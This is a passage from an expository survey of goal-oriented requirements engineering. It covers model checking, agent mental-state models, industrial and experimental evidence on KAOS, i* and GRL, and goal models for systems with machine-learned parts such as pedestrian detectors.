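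The model checker found a counterexample with two students. One wanted to pass, so the teacher gave the exam and then waited for answers from both. The problem could not arise with only one student, because the teacher would give the exam only if that student wanted to pass. Fuxman and colleagues concluded that students should register for exams, and changed the model so that the teacher could expect an answer only from a student who wanted to pass. In another check, they found that a student could prevent the teacher from ever finishing the exam by saying they would take it and then not turning up.

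Such a check covers only as many students, teachers and exams as the engineers include. The exam model had 33 types of element and 229 constraints. With one instance of each type, an exhaustive check of the whole model took about 20 to 35 minutes per property. With two of each, it exceeded the memory limit of one gigabyte. A quicker technique could still find short counterexamples in larger models, but could not rule out longer ones.

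The fault may also be in the model's description of the world. Mylopoulos gives the example of a car insurance company that a customer relies on to cover repairs. The engineers expected the company could not fulfil this goal unless a garage repaired the car. But the model checker produced a history in which a broken car started working again by itself, and the company's goal counted as fulfilled without any repair. The fix was to add the missing rule that a broken car stays broken until someone repairs it, which is a domain property in Zave and Jackson's terms.

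The model checker represents a goal only as a variable that records whether the goal exists and whether it has been fulfilled. Fuxman and colleagues' translation also drops the distinctions between goals, tasks and resources, because they do not affect the analysis. The variable can belong to a particular student or teacher, but the checker does not represent what either knows.

### Goals and knowledge as states of mind

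In *Modeling Mental States in Agent-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2006), Lapouchnian and Lespérance objected that KAOS and Tropos turned goals into objective properties of the system, even though agents interact mostly by passing on goals and information. They combined i* with the Cognitive Agents Specification Language (CASL), in which every agent has its own goals and knowledge.

CASL defines knowledge in terms of the situations an agent considers possible. Write Compat(a, s′, s) if everything that agent a knows in situation s is compatible with being in situation s′. Then

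Know(a, φ, s) = ∀s′ (Compat(a, s′, s) → φ is true in s′)

An agent that does not know whether a room is free considers possible some situations where the room is free and some where it is not. CASL defines goals in a similar way, through the situations in which everything the agent wants is true, and requires an agent's goals to be consistent with one another and with what it knows. Agents change one another's mental states through two main actions, "inform" and "request".

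Suppose a scheduling program has the goal that a participant attend a meeting. Before the program sends her a request, an analyst can't tell what she wants. After the request, if she had no conflicting goal, the analyst can derive from the model that she has the goal of attending, knows that she has it, and knows that the program has the same goal. The analyst can also derive that the program knows she has adopted it.

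Lapouchnian and Lespérance used this to represent the participants' calendars without storing them. A day is taken if the participant has the goal of attending a meeting that day, and every participant knows that she can attend only one meeting a day. If she already intends to go to a budget meeting on the 14th, she rejects a request for another meeting that day because the two goals conflict.

A simpler model can often find the same dates. Lapouchnian and Lespérance (2009), in *Using the ConGolog and CASL Formal Agent Specification Languages for the Analysis*, also simulated a scheduler in ConGolog, the language that CASL extends. ConGolog does not represent mental states, and each participant had only a list of busy days. The organiser proposed the 12th or the 14th, but one participant was busy on the 10th and 12th and the other on the 11th, 12th and 14th, so the scheduler reported failure.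 The lists were enough to detect this conflict, but mental states become useful when the analyst needs to know why somebody refuses a request or who knows about the refusal.

The difference is clearer in the exam model, whose corrected condition allows the teacher to expect an answer only from a student who wants to pass. A real teacher cannot observe what students want, so she relies on the register. Fuxman and colleagues mention registration when they explain the correction, but the condition refers directly to the student's goal. In CASL, an analyst could model registration as a message from the student and check that the teacher expects an answer only once she knows that the student wants to pass. KAOS analysts had dealt with a similar problem by giving the ambulance dispatcher records to read.

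This extra detail makes the models harder to check. CASL models need a theorem prover, whereas NuSMV searches a finite Formal Tropos model automatically. The version of CASL that Lapouchnian and Lespérance used assumes that every agent knows about every action, and that whatever an agent knows is true. It therefore cannot represent a dispatcher that is mistaken about where its ambulances are. Lapouchnian and Lespérance acknowledged that handling false information would require a more complicated account of how agents revise their beliefs.

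The rule for requests is also more realistic for programs than for people. Programmers can make a software agent adopt every goal that does not conflict with its existing ones, but a person with a free afternoon may still not want to go to the meeting. The two researchers left a detailed treatment of trust and helpfulness for later work.

### Keeping track of goals while the program runs

Both approaches analyse a model before the system is in use. Once it is running, engineers may want to know which goals it has met so far. Dalpiaz, Borgida and colleagues argued in *Runtime Goal Models* (2013) that an ordinary goal model cannot provide this information, because each goal in it stands for a class of cases. A goal model of a cash machine might contain one goal, serving a customer, but the machine may serve hundreds of customers before it is switched off. A runtime goal model therefore tracks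 each instance of a goal separately. Once an instance has started, its state is running, waiting, succeeded or failed.

The analysts first add rules about order, repetition and alternatives to the goal model. In Dalpiaz and colleagues' example, a meeting scheduler has to collect the participants' timetables before it chooses a time and a place, which it can do in either order. To collect the timetables, it can either retrieve online calendars or send emails, and if the emails fail, somebody has to phone the participants. A monitoring algorithm then reads the system's events one by one and works out their effect on the higher goals:

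| Event | Emailing participants | Collecting timetables | Scheduling the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first email starts | Running | Running | Running |
| A second email fails | Failed | Running | Running |
| Phoning the participants succeeds | Failed | Succeeded | Running |
| Somebody starts choosing a time by hand, then pauses | Failed | Succeeded | Waiting |

The failed email does not make the higher goals fail, because the model allows phone calls as a fallback. Without this fallback, the scheduler would have failed to collect the timetables.

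These records are data structures about goals. A record becomes an implemented goal if the program uses it to decide what to do next, such as whether to start phoning people. If the program only writes "failed" in a log, the record doesn't affect its behaviour. Dalpiaz and colleagues dealt with monitoring and diagnosis, and left the choice of a new course of action for later. The record can also be wrong if the reported events are wrong. If the system reports an email as sent but it never arrives, the model will show a success.

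By 2013, Dalpiaz and colleagues had worked through the scheduler's events on paper and written a small program that checked whether a sequence of events obeyed the rules, but they had not yet built a complete monitoring system. Some sequences had more than one interpretation, for instance when it was unclear which of two higher goals an event belonged to. They assumed a separate technique would settle such cases.

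### Why engineers could find the goal

In all of this work, engineers could trace a goal between the diagram and the program because people had written both. Lapouchnian and Lespérance translated diagrams into formal code by fixed rules, so they could usually trace a failed proof to a particular piece of code and from there to part of the diagram. Bresciani and colleagues could trace parts of their detailed design back to the first analysis of what citizens wanted, even where the code did not mention a goal.

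Another programmer can also read the rules that select plans and see whether they use a stored goal, but nobody writes such rules for a learned component.

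## How goal models fared in industry and in experiments (2004–2019)

A goal model is useful to engineers only if they have the resources to build it and can read it correctly. The inventors' worked examples are poor evidence that engineers can do this, because the inventors knew the notation and usually knew what the example should reveal. Industrial projects, training courses, surveys and a few experiments provide better evidence. Few companies adopted the methods in full, and engineers who tried them tended to keep the broad ideas but drop or confuse the finer distinctions.

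### The cost of a KAOS project

By 2008, engineers had used KAOS in about 25 industrial projects, according to van Lamsweerde. Roughly the first 20 took place at CEDITI, a consultancy spun off from his university. Their subjects included test suites for rocket launches, supermarket discounts, a hospital emergency service and a newspaper's back office. He published figures for seven systems, whose models contained 56 to 640 goals and 8 to 315 agents. The requirements documents were 100 to 300 pages long.

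A medium-sized project took 3 to 8 person-months, with one or two consultants working for two to five months. In 2004 van Lamsweerde gave a typical division of the work, which the last column applies to a project of 6 person-months:

| Activity | Share of effort | Person-months out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing stakeholders | 16% | 1.0 |
| Writing up interviews and studying other sources | 27% | 1.6 |
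| Modelling goals, objects, agents and operations | 33% | 2.0 |
| Checking the model with stakeholders, negotiating and revising | 9% | 0.5 |
| Other work | 15% | 0.9 |

His rule of thumb was that modelling takes about twice as much effort as interviewing, but modelling took only about a third of the total effort. Interviewing, writing up and background reading together took 43%, and a project without a goal model would presumably still need most of that work.

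Van Lamsweerde reports that in most of the projects, the customers agreed that the requirements document was far better than any they had seen before. This is the inventor's own account, and nobody gave a similar project to equally skilled consultants who did not use KAOS, so the improvement might have come from the months of careful interviewing. He did not report whether the finished systems worked better. He acknowledged that a customer can learn little from good requirements about the quality of the program that follows, and that companies have to pay for requirements before they know whether the project will succeed. He thought this helped to explain why so few companies invested in them. In 2008 he compared practitioners to smokers who know that smoking is unhealthy but carry on.

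### KAOS cut down for Huawei

In 2013, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei began looking for a better way to handle requirements. A customer's request passed from the business department to a product team, then to research and development, and then to the designers of individual modules. Huawei hoped goal models would help preserve the reason for each requirement as it moved between teams. *Improving Requirements Engineering through Goal-oriented Models and Tools* (Ponsard and Darimont, 2017) describes what happened when the company adopted KAOS with Objectiver, a commercial tool for drawing KAOS models.

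The trainers first taught the whole method at research sites across China. Early trials showed that it was too complex, so Huawei kept the goal and responsibility models and dropped the object and operation models. Its engineers already had domain models that served the same purpose as the KAOS object model. They replaced the operation model with "specification by example", in which engineers describe a requirement through concrete cases that can also be used as tests.

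In one example, the goal is to report each zone's status inside a car park, and the reason is an obstacle, that drivers cannot find a space. The engineers then write cases in a fixed form: given that something is counting the cars in a zone, when a car enters or leaves, then the display shows the number of free spaces or says that the zone is full. Ponsard and Darimont point out that "given", "when" and "then" are close to the conditions that KAOS analysts attach to operations. Huawei therefore gave up the KAOS notation for operations but kept much of the idea behind it.

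After more than three years, the tool had fewer than 30 active users at Huawei, which had more than 170,000 employees, over 45% of them in research and development. Huawei had tried the approach on only a few pilot projects, and Ponsard and Darimont wrote that they could not yet measure any gain in quality or productivity. Darimont worked for the company that sells Objectiver, so their account is unlikely to be too harsh. Much of the effort went into features unrelated to goals, such as links to Microsoft Word, support for Chinese characters and a way for several people to edit a model at once.

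### Engineers learning GRL

Huawei struggled with the size of the method, but a course in Germany suggests that the basic ideas are easier. *Teaching Goal Modeling to Engineering Professionals* (Daun, Keller and Brings, 2017) describes a course on GRL, the standardised relative of i*, at a company with more than 85,000 employees that makes safety-critical embedded systems. The engineers taking it had never studied software engineering or used conceptual models. They learned from videos, scripts and exercises, and applied what they learned to one of the company's products, with conference calls every two weeks and a full-day workshop every month.

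The engineers understood goal models much faster than the other models in the course, which described a system's context, behaviour, functions and architecture. According to Daun and colleagues, their first goal model of the product was technically quite good and represented the product's purpose adequately. Its main weakness was its flat structure. The engineers knew which goals belonged together and placed them side by side, but they did not connect them to a shared higher goal. They saw the advantage of a hierarchy only after the teachers pointed it out. A hierarchy lets an engineer, for example, show a stakeholder just the branch that concerns them.

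The teachers also adapted the language. In i*, actors are often people and organisations with their own interests. Daun and colleagues taught this original idea but recommended using actors to represent the product and its neighbouring systems, for instance to record that the product relies on a measurement from another system's sensor. They taught the engineers to use GRL's "belief" element to note why somebody had made an early design decision, such as which law had led to which measure. A belief in such a diagram is a comment for later engineers and need not represent a belief held by the product or its neighbours.

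The report includes no participant numbers or test scores, and the teachers judged their own course. Reports on teaching goal models to students also conflict. According to Daun and colleagues' summary, one pair of teachers found over six years that i* was unpopular, especially with inexperienced students, while another group found that students appreciated it. Several teachers reported that students struggled with actors and dependencies, the features that most distinguish i* from a plain hierarchy of goals.

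### Concepts that experts confuse

In *Understandability of Goal Concepts by Requirements Engineering Experts* (2014), Engelsman and Wieringa measured such difficulties more directly. They studied ARMOR, a language they had developed to add goals to ArchiMate, a standard notation for drawing a company's business processes and computer systems. ARMOR borrows its concepts from several sources, including i*, Tropos and KAOS.

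The two researchers had already run two quasi-experiments (experiments without random assignment to groups) with practising enterprise architects, who plan how a company's computer systems serve its business. Only five concepts were used correctly by more than half of these architects. To see whether experts would do better, the researchers repeated the test with 18 volunteers at a requirements engineering conference. Nine had doctorates, and nine said they could teach a requirements notation. The volunteers heard a 30-minute lecture on ARMOR and then had 50 minutes to draw goal models of a case much simpler than the architects' real problems.

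Engelsman compared each use of a concept with its intended use. The percentages below are the shares of people who always used a concept correctly, among those who used it at all:

| Concept | Meaning in ARMOR | Always correct | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder | A person or group with an interest | 100% | None |
| Influence | One goal helps or harms another | 89% | Using it in place of decomposition |
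| Goal | An end that a stakeholder wants to achieve | 88% | Writing a driver or a requirement as a goal |
| Assessment | The result of analysing a stakeholder's concern | 82% | Confusing it with a goal |
| Realization | A means brings about an end | 78% | Using it to connect two requirements |
| Requirement | An end that one component must realize | 73% | Writing a goal as a requirement |
| Driver | A key interest of a stakeholder | 71% | Writing a goal as a driver |
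| Decomposition | An intention divides into several others | 19% | Confusing it with influence |

The experts did better than the architects but made the same kinds of mistake, which Engelsman and Wieringa blamed on the number of concepts in the language and the small differences in meaning between them. Participants in all the experiments asked why the language needed drivers, assessments and requirements as well as goals. People also judged their own understanding poorly. Eleven of the 18 experts did not rate decomposition as hard, but only three used it correctly.

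The result for decomposition is the most worrying, because dividing goals into subgoals is central to every goal-modelling method. The engineers in Germany had also left decomposition out of their first model. But part of the difficulty may come from ARMOR's definition. Suppose a company wants satisfied customers and also wants its staff to answer the phone within ten seconds. It is hard to tell from ARMOR's definitions whether answering quickly is a part of satisfying customers or only an influence on it. In KAOS, the test is whether the subgoals together guarantee the parent goal. Answering quickly does not guarantee satisfied customers, so an analyst would have to find the missing subgoals or treat customer satisfaction as a softgoal. Nobody in the experiment used KAOS, so the results cannot show whether people would make fewer mistakes with that test.

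Eighteen volunteers are too few for firm percentages. Engelsman also both taught the language and marked the results, and his lecture could have caused some of the confusion. But he and Wieringa were reporting faults in their own language, so they had little reason to exaggerate them.

They also related their results to earlier studies. Matulevičius and Heymans had compared i* with KAOS and found similar problems with goal languages, including poorly defined concepts and a lack of guidance on how to use them. Carvallo and Franch had used i* to design the architecture of hybrid systems and thought that both modellers and stakeholders could work with it if it were simpler.

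### The symbols of i*

Some of the confusion may come from how the diagrams look. In *Visual syntax does matter*, Moody, Heymans and Matulevičius (2010) examined every symbol in i* against nine diagram-design principles that Moody had derived from research on perception and thinking. One principle is that concepts and symbols should match one to one.

They counted 31 concepts in i* but only 16 visually distinct symbols. Two concepts had a spare symbol, and symbols with several meanings accounted for 17 cases of what they called overload, so the count comes out as

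31 + 2 − 17 = 16

The overloaded symbols were all links. For example, the same arrow can stand for nine kinds of contribution, so readers have to read a label to tell "Help" from "Hurt". Moody and colleagues thought readers would notice differences in colour, shape or thickness much faster than differences in text.

Other symbols look too similar. An agent is a circle with a straight line near the top, while a role is a circle with a curved line near the bottom, and people often mix them up. A dependency is a line with a letter D on each side, and the direction the Ds face shows who relies on whom. But a capital D looks nearly the same from both directions, so a hasty reader could conclude that a hospital relies on a patient when the analyst meant the opposite. Moody and colleagues suggested using an ordinary arrow instead.

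They also criticised i* for lacking an official metamodel, which is a precise list of a language's concepts and the permitted links between them. They had to reconstruct one from an online guide. As an exercise, they tried to draw their own theory in i*, with the nine principles as goals that contribute to the goal of an effective notation. The grammar in the guide did not allow this, a fault that better symbols would not repair. Only a task could have parts or be the means to a goal, and contributions could point only to softgoals or beliefs.

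The critique applied general findings about perception, and its three authors had not yet tested their proposed symbols on readers. Moody and Heymans later tested them with Caire and Genon. *On the Impact of Semantic Transparency on Understanding and Reviewing Social Goal Models* (Santos, Gralha and colleagues, 2025) summarises their experiments, in which people tried to guess the meaning of symbols without any explanation. The experiments compared the standard symbols with the critique's proposed set and with two sets by novices. People recognised symbols more often and misread them less when the symbols suggested their meaning.

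Guessing what an isolated symbol means is different from reading a diagram, which usually comes with a key. Santos and colleagues therefore took the most recognisable symbol for each concept and tested whole diagrams on 57 people, mostly students, nearly all of whom had no experience of i*. They showed each person a video of about seven minutes and then recorded their eye movements. The tasks were to answer a question about a correct diagram of a company acquiring goods and to find defects planted in a diagram of a road-toll system.

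The new symbols did not make people faster or more accurate. On the first task, people found an average of 72% of the relevant elements with the standard symbols and 68% with the new ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. With the new symbols, people looked at the key less often while answering the question (an average of 118 times instead of 165) but more often while searching for defects (141 instead of 84). Santos and colleagues concluded that the new symbols reduce visual effort, but the defect-search result suggests the opposite. Technical faults also left only 12 usable recordings for each task with the standard symbols, too few to detect a modest improvement.

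Only 2 of the 12 people given the standard symbols and 7 of the 30 given the new ones correctly reported even one planted defect. The task was difficult for beginners because the defects were breaches of the i* grammar and the researchers had told people only to look for "defects". An analyst cannot assume that a diagram is well formed just because stakeholders looked at it and raised no objection, though the result does not mean that a doctor would overlook a wrong goal in a diagram of her own hospital.

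### From research papers to practice

Researchers published a lot on goal models while companies used them very little. For *Goal-oriented requirements engineering: an extended systematic mapping study*, Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues (2019) searched the Scopus database in December 2015 and found 966 publications, 394 of which nobody had cited. They examined the 350 with at least three citations and kept 246, rejecting the other 104 as off topic.

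Of these 246 papers, 91% proposed something new, such as a language, an extension or an algorithm. About 13% used i*, 13% used KAOS and 5% used Tropos. Another 29% fell outside the main named frameworks, and 52 frameworks appeared in one paper each. The papers proposed methods more often than they tested them. About 53%, or roughly 130, contained a case study, but only 7% contained a controlled experiment. Horkoff and colleagues counted case studies fairly loosely, since these were often hard to tell from detailed illustrations. Their sample favours older papers, which had had more time to collect citations.

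In *Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?* (2017), Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues looked more closely at the case studies in the same 246 papers. According to a summary on the website Chuniversiteit, they counted 120 papers with case studies, slightly fewer than Horkoff and colleagues. In 83.3% of these, researchers carried out the study under artificial conditions, so only 20 papers had a study in a real project. About three-quarters of the 120 were meant to show that a new approach was feasible, and the rest to test whether an existing approach was useful. In most, the researchers did not ask practitioners for feedback, and 86% of the papers had no co-author from industry or an applied research institute.

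Mavin and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners they knew personally. About two-thirds of those who replied had heard of the formal approaches, but few used them. Those who had used them saw benefits but worried about the extra work and whether the models would scale to large systems. Others said they did not need such an approach or that it was too hard to adopt. Although many thought in terms of goals, they did not agree on what a goal was. Since the recipients were acquaintances of researchers in the field, they probably knew more about goal models than most practitioners, and use among practitioners in general may well have been lower.

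A larger survey supports this. In *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering*, Wagner, Méndez Fernández and colleagues (2018) asked 228 organisations in ten countries how they documented requirements, allowing more than one answer. For goal models, 26% said they used free text and 14% used text with a fixed pattern. Only 6% used semi-formal notations, such as diagrams, and 5% used formal ones. By contrast, 39% had semi-formal models of use cases, which describe how a user and a system interact step by step. The researchers had expected semi-formal and formal goal models to be common, but dropped that assumption from their theory after seeing the answers.

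A "goal model" written as free text may be little more than a list of aims. Such a list can still be useful, but nobody can trace satisfaction labels through it or check that the subgoals entail the parent goal. Wagner and colleagues suggested that text was enough in many projects, particularly where people use a written requirement mainly as a reminder to discuss it.

### The parts engineers kept

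Practitioners kept the habit of asking "why?" more than any other part of goal modelling. CEDITI's consultants built their models by asking why and how about statements in interviews and documents, which requires no special notation. Huawei's engineers used a sentence pattern that states who needs something, what they need and why. The engineers in Germany linked each written requirement to a goal and traced other design documents from there. They were at first astonished that they would have to update the goals later, because they were used to leaving requirements unchanged after the requirements phase.

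Alternatives were also popular, especially with decision-makers. Van Lamsweerde found that business managers studied the alternative ways of refining a goal and assigning responsibility for it, but took little interest in technical diagrams of the system's objects. His customers also found goal diagrams more helpful in negotiations than use case diagrams, which he called "fairly vague". This is his impression from his own projects, however, and the survey figures show that use cases were much more common in practice. Huawei considered responsibility valuable enough to keep when it removed half of the method.

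Engineers mostly avoided formal logic but still got some of its benefits. Analysts who knew no temporal logic used the proven refinement patterns as informal prompts, which worked "surprisingly well" according to van Lamsweerde and exposed doubtful refinements in a number of projects. Asking what could obstruct a goal also helped analysts find missing requirements, even in projects where a failure would not have endangered anyone.

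Engineers had most trouble with distinctions that did not change what they had to do next. It makes little difference to someone building the system whether an interest is a driver or a goal, but they need to know whether the dispatch program or the radio operator must keep the ambulance records accurate. This may be why assigned goals proved more practical than the richer descriptions of actors in i*. The experiments do not settle this, because they tested whether people could draw and read the diagrams. Neither Engelsman and Wieringa nor Santos and colleagues tested whether a goal an analyst had attributed to an actor helped anyone predict what the actor would do.

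## Goal models for systems with machine-learned parts (2019–2026)

Engineers can assign a goal to a component even if nobody has written its rules. A carmaker can make a camera system responsible for detecting pedestrians, just as KAOS analysts made an autopilot responsible for reverse thrust. Showing that the camera system meets the goal is much harder, because its behaviour comes from training. Interest in such systems has grown since about 2019, but little of the research concerns requirements themselves. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 163 papers from 2016 to 2022 and classed only 9 under eliciting and specifying requirements.

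### Measures in place of a written specification

"Return only images that contain stop signs" is a clear wish, but it doesn't tell a programmer how to recognise a stop sign. Berry used this example in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) to ask what a specification could be when nobody can write the rules. Developers instead collect labelled images, train a model on them and measure how often it is right. In *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues relay Kästner's argument that the trained model is a kind of specification, learned from data. Its behaviour can therefore be wrong even if programmers implemented the learning algorithm correctly.

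Berry's answer is that a specification for such a component has three parts: the measures that developers use to evaluate it, the values of those measures that are acceptable, and the facts about its use that explain why. His main measures are recall, the share of correct answers that the program finds, and precision, the share of its answers that are correct. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and a program returns 400 images, of which 190 really do. Then

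recall = 190 / 200 = 95%

precision = 190 / 400 = 47.5%

Whether these figures are good enough depends on what the program is used for. They are quite good for collecting training images, because people can check the 400 images and discard the 210 wrong ones, which is less work than searching all 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same program would be dangerous. Nobody would have time to check the program's answers, and more than half of the car's stops would be for signs that weren't there, so other cars might hit it from behind.

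Berry also sets a minimum for precision, because recall alone would not exclude a detector that reports a stop sign in every image. Such a detector has a recall of 100%, much as the mine's pump controller could satisfy its goal by never switching the pump off.

Berry suggests using the recall and precision of people doing the same task as the acceptable values. He guesses that both are about 99% for stop signs, but adds that somebody should test this. Averages can also mislead, because a pedestrian detector could match people's average recall and still miss nearly every child if the test images contained few children.

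Berry counts the training data as part of the specification S in Zave and Jackson's formula, so logic alone can no longer settle whether a learned component meets S. The domain properties K must also include the claim that the data are true and representative.

In a KAOS model, the refinement can remain purely logical. Suppose an analyst divides the goal that a car stops for pedestrians into two subgoals, detecting every pedestrian and braking after every detection. If both subgoals hold, the car stops. But tests can show only that the detector succeeds in, say, 999 of 1,000 encounters. The analyst can then conclude only that the car stops at a certain rate, in encounters like those in the tests.

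### From business goals to training data

Before training a model, a team has to decide what the model should predict. Nalchigar and Yu developed the GR4ML framework for this purpose, partly between 2017 and 2021, drawing on Yu's experience with i*. Its Business View links people's goals to the decisions they make and the questions they need to answer. In the University of Toronto's example, a bank's case worker wants to process applications, and the bank measures her by the average time she takes. To decide on each credit application, she needs to know how risky it is. A trained model provides the answer by labelling each applicant's risk high or low. Two other views cover choosing the algorithm and preparing the data.

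GR4ML therefore assigns the goal to the case worker and only a question to the model. This makes it easier to notice when success at one doesn't mean success at the other. A model that labelled applicants quickly but badly would still reduce the average processing time, so the bank would also need a goal for decision quality. The framework also includes reusable patterns that connect common business problems to suitable designs. Pei and colleagues say that three of these patterns came from projects at IBM.

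Goal models can also cover training data. In *Data Requirement Goal Modeling for Machine Learning Systems*, Yamani, AlAmoudi and colleagues (2025) built a general model of this kind for people who are not experts in machine learning. It uses GRL, the standardised relative of i*. The actor at the top, called "Data", has softgoals for data quantity, quality, management and ethics. The levels below contain more specific softgoals, such as completeness and freedom from discrimination, and tasks that help to satisfy them, such as removing redundant records.

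Users adapt the goal model by following two flow charts, one about the type of prediction and one about its context. For instance, fresh data matter much more for a machine-learned model that the team will retrain every month than for one it will never update. They then score a dataset, and the scores spread upwards through the graph. Yamani and colleagues suggest accepting a dataset only if the actor at the top scores at least 70 out of 100.

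They tried this on a project that aimed to diagnose anaemia from videos of patients' fingertips. The project's researchers had planned to record 100 people, and the planned dataset scored well in the goal model. The researchers recorded only 80, with too few men, people with fair skin and people with moderate or severe anaemia. Even after they removed some of the healthy participants, the four classes of patient were still unbalanced, in the ratio 3:5:12:40. They had also recorded people in different rooms, and the lights had begun to fade towards the end. The collected data scored poorly, which fits the project's outcome. The trained model missed many cases and was inaccurate for people with fair skin, and the researchers abandoned the project.

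The measure of quantity is less convincing. Yamani and colleagues use a rule of thumb of ten examples per class or per input feature, whichever total is larger. With four classes, they set the threshold at 40 people, which the project easily passed. But the camera recorded three colours under each of four lights. If the team used all twelve averages as input features, the same rule would require 120 people, and the project would have failed on quantity too.

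In a second example, researchers found that two years of data were enough to forecast hourly sunlight for a solar farm in one city. Two years were not enough for another city, Najran, because several months were missing and the rainfall in those years was unusual. Yamani and colleagues already knew how both projects had turned out, so the examples show that the model can describe known problems with data but not that it would have predicted them. A score of 70 also doesn't guarantee that a model trained on the data will meet its own goal.

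### Tracing a missed pedestrian to its cause

Engineers usually discover such problems through failures. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposed REAL, a framework that uses failures to revise a KAOS model. Its example is a car with a neural network that detects pedestrians and a hand-written controller that brakes. The top goal is that pedestrians can cross safely. It has two subgoals, assigned to the detector and the controller, and relies on the domain property that pedestrians are visible. Smooth braking is a softgoal, which an emergency stop would obstruct.

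REAL starts by searching for failures. Engineers write a grammar that lists the possible people, surroundings and behaviours, and a program combines these into scenarios, such as a child crossing from left to right in fog. The program favours scenarios that make the car collide, brake late or brake unnecessarily. CARLA, a driving simulator, then runs each one. If θ stands for the settings of a scenario and K(θ) for the facts about the world under those settings, a failure is a case where

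K(θ), S ⊭ R

The failure counts against the car only if the car ought to handle the scenario. Bennaceur and colleagues treated extreme fog as beyond what the car ought to handle, but included fog at 50% on the simulator's scale.

The engineers then group similar failures, describe what they share as an obstacle, and attach it to the part of the goal model that it defeats. In the baseline system, the detector consistently missed children, even in clear weather. The children were visible, so the visibility assumption held and the obstacle, "pedestrian size too small", belonged under the detection goal. A likely cause was too few small figures in the training data. In fog, the visibility assumption itself was doubtful. A third group of failures involved bright clothing and cluttered backgrounds, which showed that "visible" needed a more exact definition.

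Placing the obstacle narrows down the cause but does not settle it, because engineers could respond to a missed child in several ways. Bennaceur and colleagues compared changes at four levels:

| Level | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use a larger version of the network | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked too late at short distances |
| Data | Train further on 1,000 labelled examples of children | In scenarios that had always failed, collisions fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in fog rose from 0% to 100% |
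| Data | Train further on 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| System | Start braking at 30% confidence and brake fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirements | State limits for visibility, delay and confidence | The guarantees became more precise |

The success of the 1,000 examples seems to confirm that the problem was in the data, but the network may have improved partly because it had now seen simulated people, whatever their size. It had originally learned from COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, whereas the extra examples came from the same simulator as the tests. Further training on 1,000 simulated adults would have helped to separate the two explanations.

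Bennaceur and colleagues blamed the car's late braking with the larger network on slower processing, which took 7.22 milliseconds per image instead of 5.62. But a car travelling at 50 km/h covers only about 2 centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Unless the delay builds up over many images, something else probably made the car brake late. They also gave no figure for how often the cautious braking slowed the car unnecessarily, which matters for the softgoal of smooth braking.

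The tests were too small to establish a low failure rate. The original fog experiment used five runs for each type of pedestrian, and a car that fails 45% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all five. The search for scenarios cannot establish a rate either, because it deliberately looks for failures. It also covers only what the grammar contains, so it cannot test how the car responds to a dog running into the road unless someone has included dogs in the grammar.

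Changing the requirements carries the same risk here as it did for the ambulances that "had not broken down". If engineers respond to a collision in fog by declaring that the car is not for use in fog, the model is consistent again, but pedestrians are no safer unless something stops people from driving it in fog. REAL leaves such decisions to stakeholders, but none took part in its evaluation. Bennaceur and colleagues also grouped the failures by hand and did not compare REAL with another way of handling requirements.

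### What students left out

*Teaching Requirements Engineering for AI* (Batista, Lima and Conte, 2024) reports a classroom study in which 34 software engineering students in Brazil were taught KAOS. None had used goal models before. After a lecture and a group exercise, each student had about 100 minutes to write requirements for an AI system from a one-paragraph description.

Thirty of the students applied KAOS correctly or with minor faults. Batista and colleagues then checked these 30 students' requirements against a list of 18 questions:

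| What the requirements covered | Share of the 30 students |
|---|---|
| What users expect from the system | 100% |
| How to collect feedback | 97% |
| Which features the model will use | 50% |
| Possible errors | 43% |
| When and how users should take control | 33% |
| All potential users | 20% |

The students described the system's purpose well but were weak on what could go wrong. KAOS includes obstacles for modelling what could go wrong, so the weakness may come from the teaching or the time available rather than the method. The results can't show whether KAOS helped, because no group did the same task without it, and the lecture had also covered the six areas that the checklist came from. Half of the 30 students who answered a survey agreed that goal models made it easier to define requirements for AI systems, and 17% disagreed.

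Several students complained that they did not know when to stop refining a goal. The KAOS rule is to stop once a single agent can be made responsible for the goal. With a learned component, that happens surprisingly early. "Detect every pedestrian" can already be assigned to one agent, but nobody could build the detector from that sentence alone.

### Checking goals while the vehicle moves

Engineers can't foresee every condition, so they may want a vehicle to check whether its detector has become unreliable. *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Langford, 2022) describes MoDALAS, a framework for this, and demonstrates it on a small rover. The rover's detector was trained mainly on images taken in clear weather, but a rover on a construction site might have to drive through dust.

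Each goal in the rover's KAOS model, such as keeping a minimum distance from any object, has a formula that software can evaluate from the rover's measurements. The rover can't directly measure whether its detector has missed a person, because that would require a better detector. Langford therefore added a second neural network, called a behaviour oracle, which predicts from the same camera image how well the detector will perform. To train the oracle, engineers add simulated dust or rain to images and record how the detector's performance changes.

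The rover uses the oracle's predictions to determine whether either of two obstacles is present. If the detector's performance is "degraded", the rover slows down and keeps farther from objects. If it is "compromised", the rover runs a fail-safe procedure, such as stopping. These are ordinary KAOS responses to obstacles, except that the rover selects them while driving. The goals in the rover's control software are implemented goals, because changing one of the formulas would change what the rover does. The detector still has only an assigned goal.

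Langford also allows goals to be partly satisfied. The goal for tyre pressure scores 1 at 221 kilopascals and falls to 0 at 207 or 235, so a pressure of 214 scores 0.5. The score reflects how much deviation the engineers are willing to accept. It is not a rate of success like the percentages in Letier and van Lamsweerde's work, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the rover will stop half of the time.

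*MoDALAS*, the conference paper that introduced the framework, states in its abstract that the aim is to use learned components only in conditions comparable to those that engineers had already tested. How well this works depends on the oracle, which is itself a learned component. An oracle trained on dust and rain may misjudge smoke. The oracle also receives the same image as the detector, so conditions that impair the detector may also mislead the oracle.

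### Two sensors in the same fog

A simple calculation shows how much such shared failures can matter. Suppose a car's detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, its brakes fail 1 time in 10,000, and the carmaker's target is at most 2 failures in 10,000 encounters. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the car fails to stop with probability

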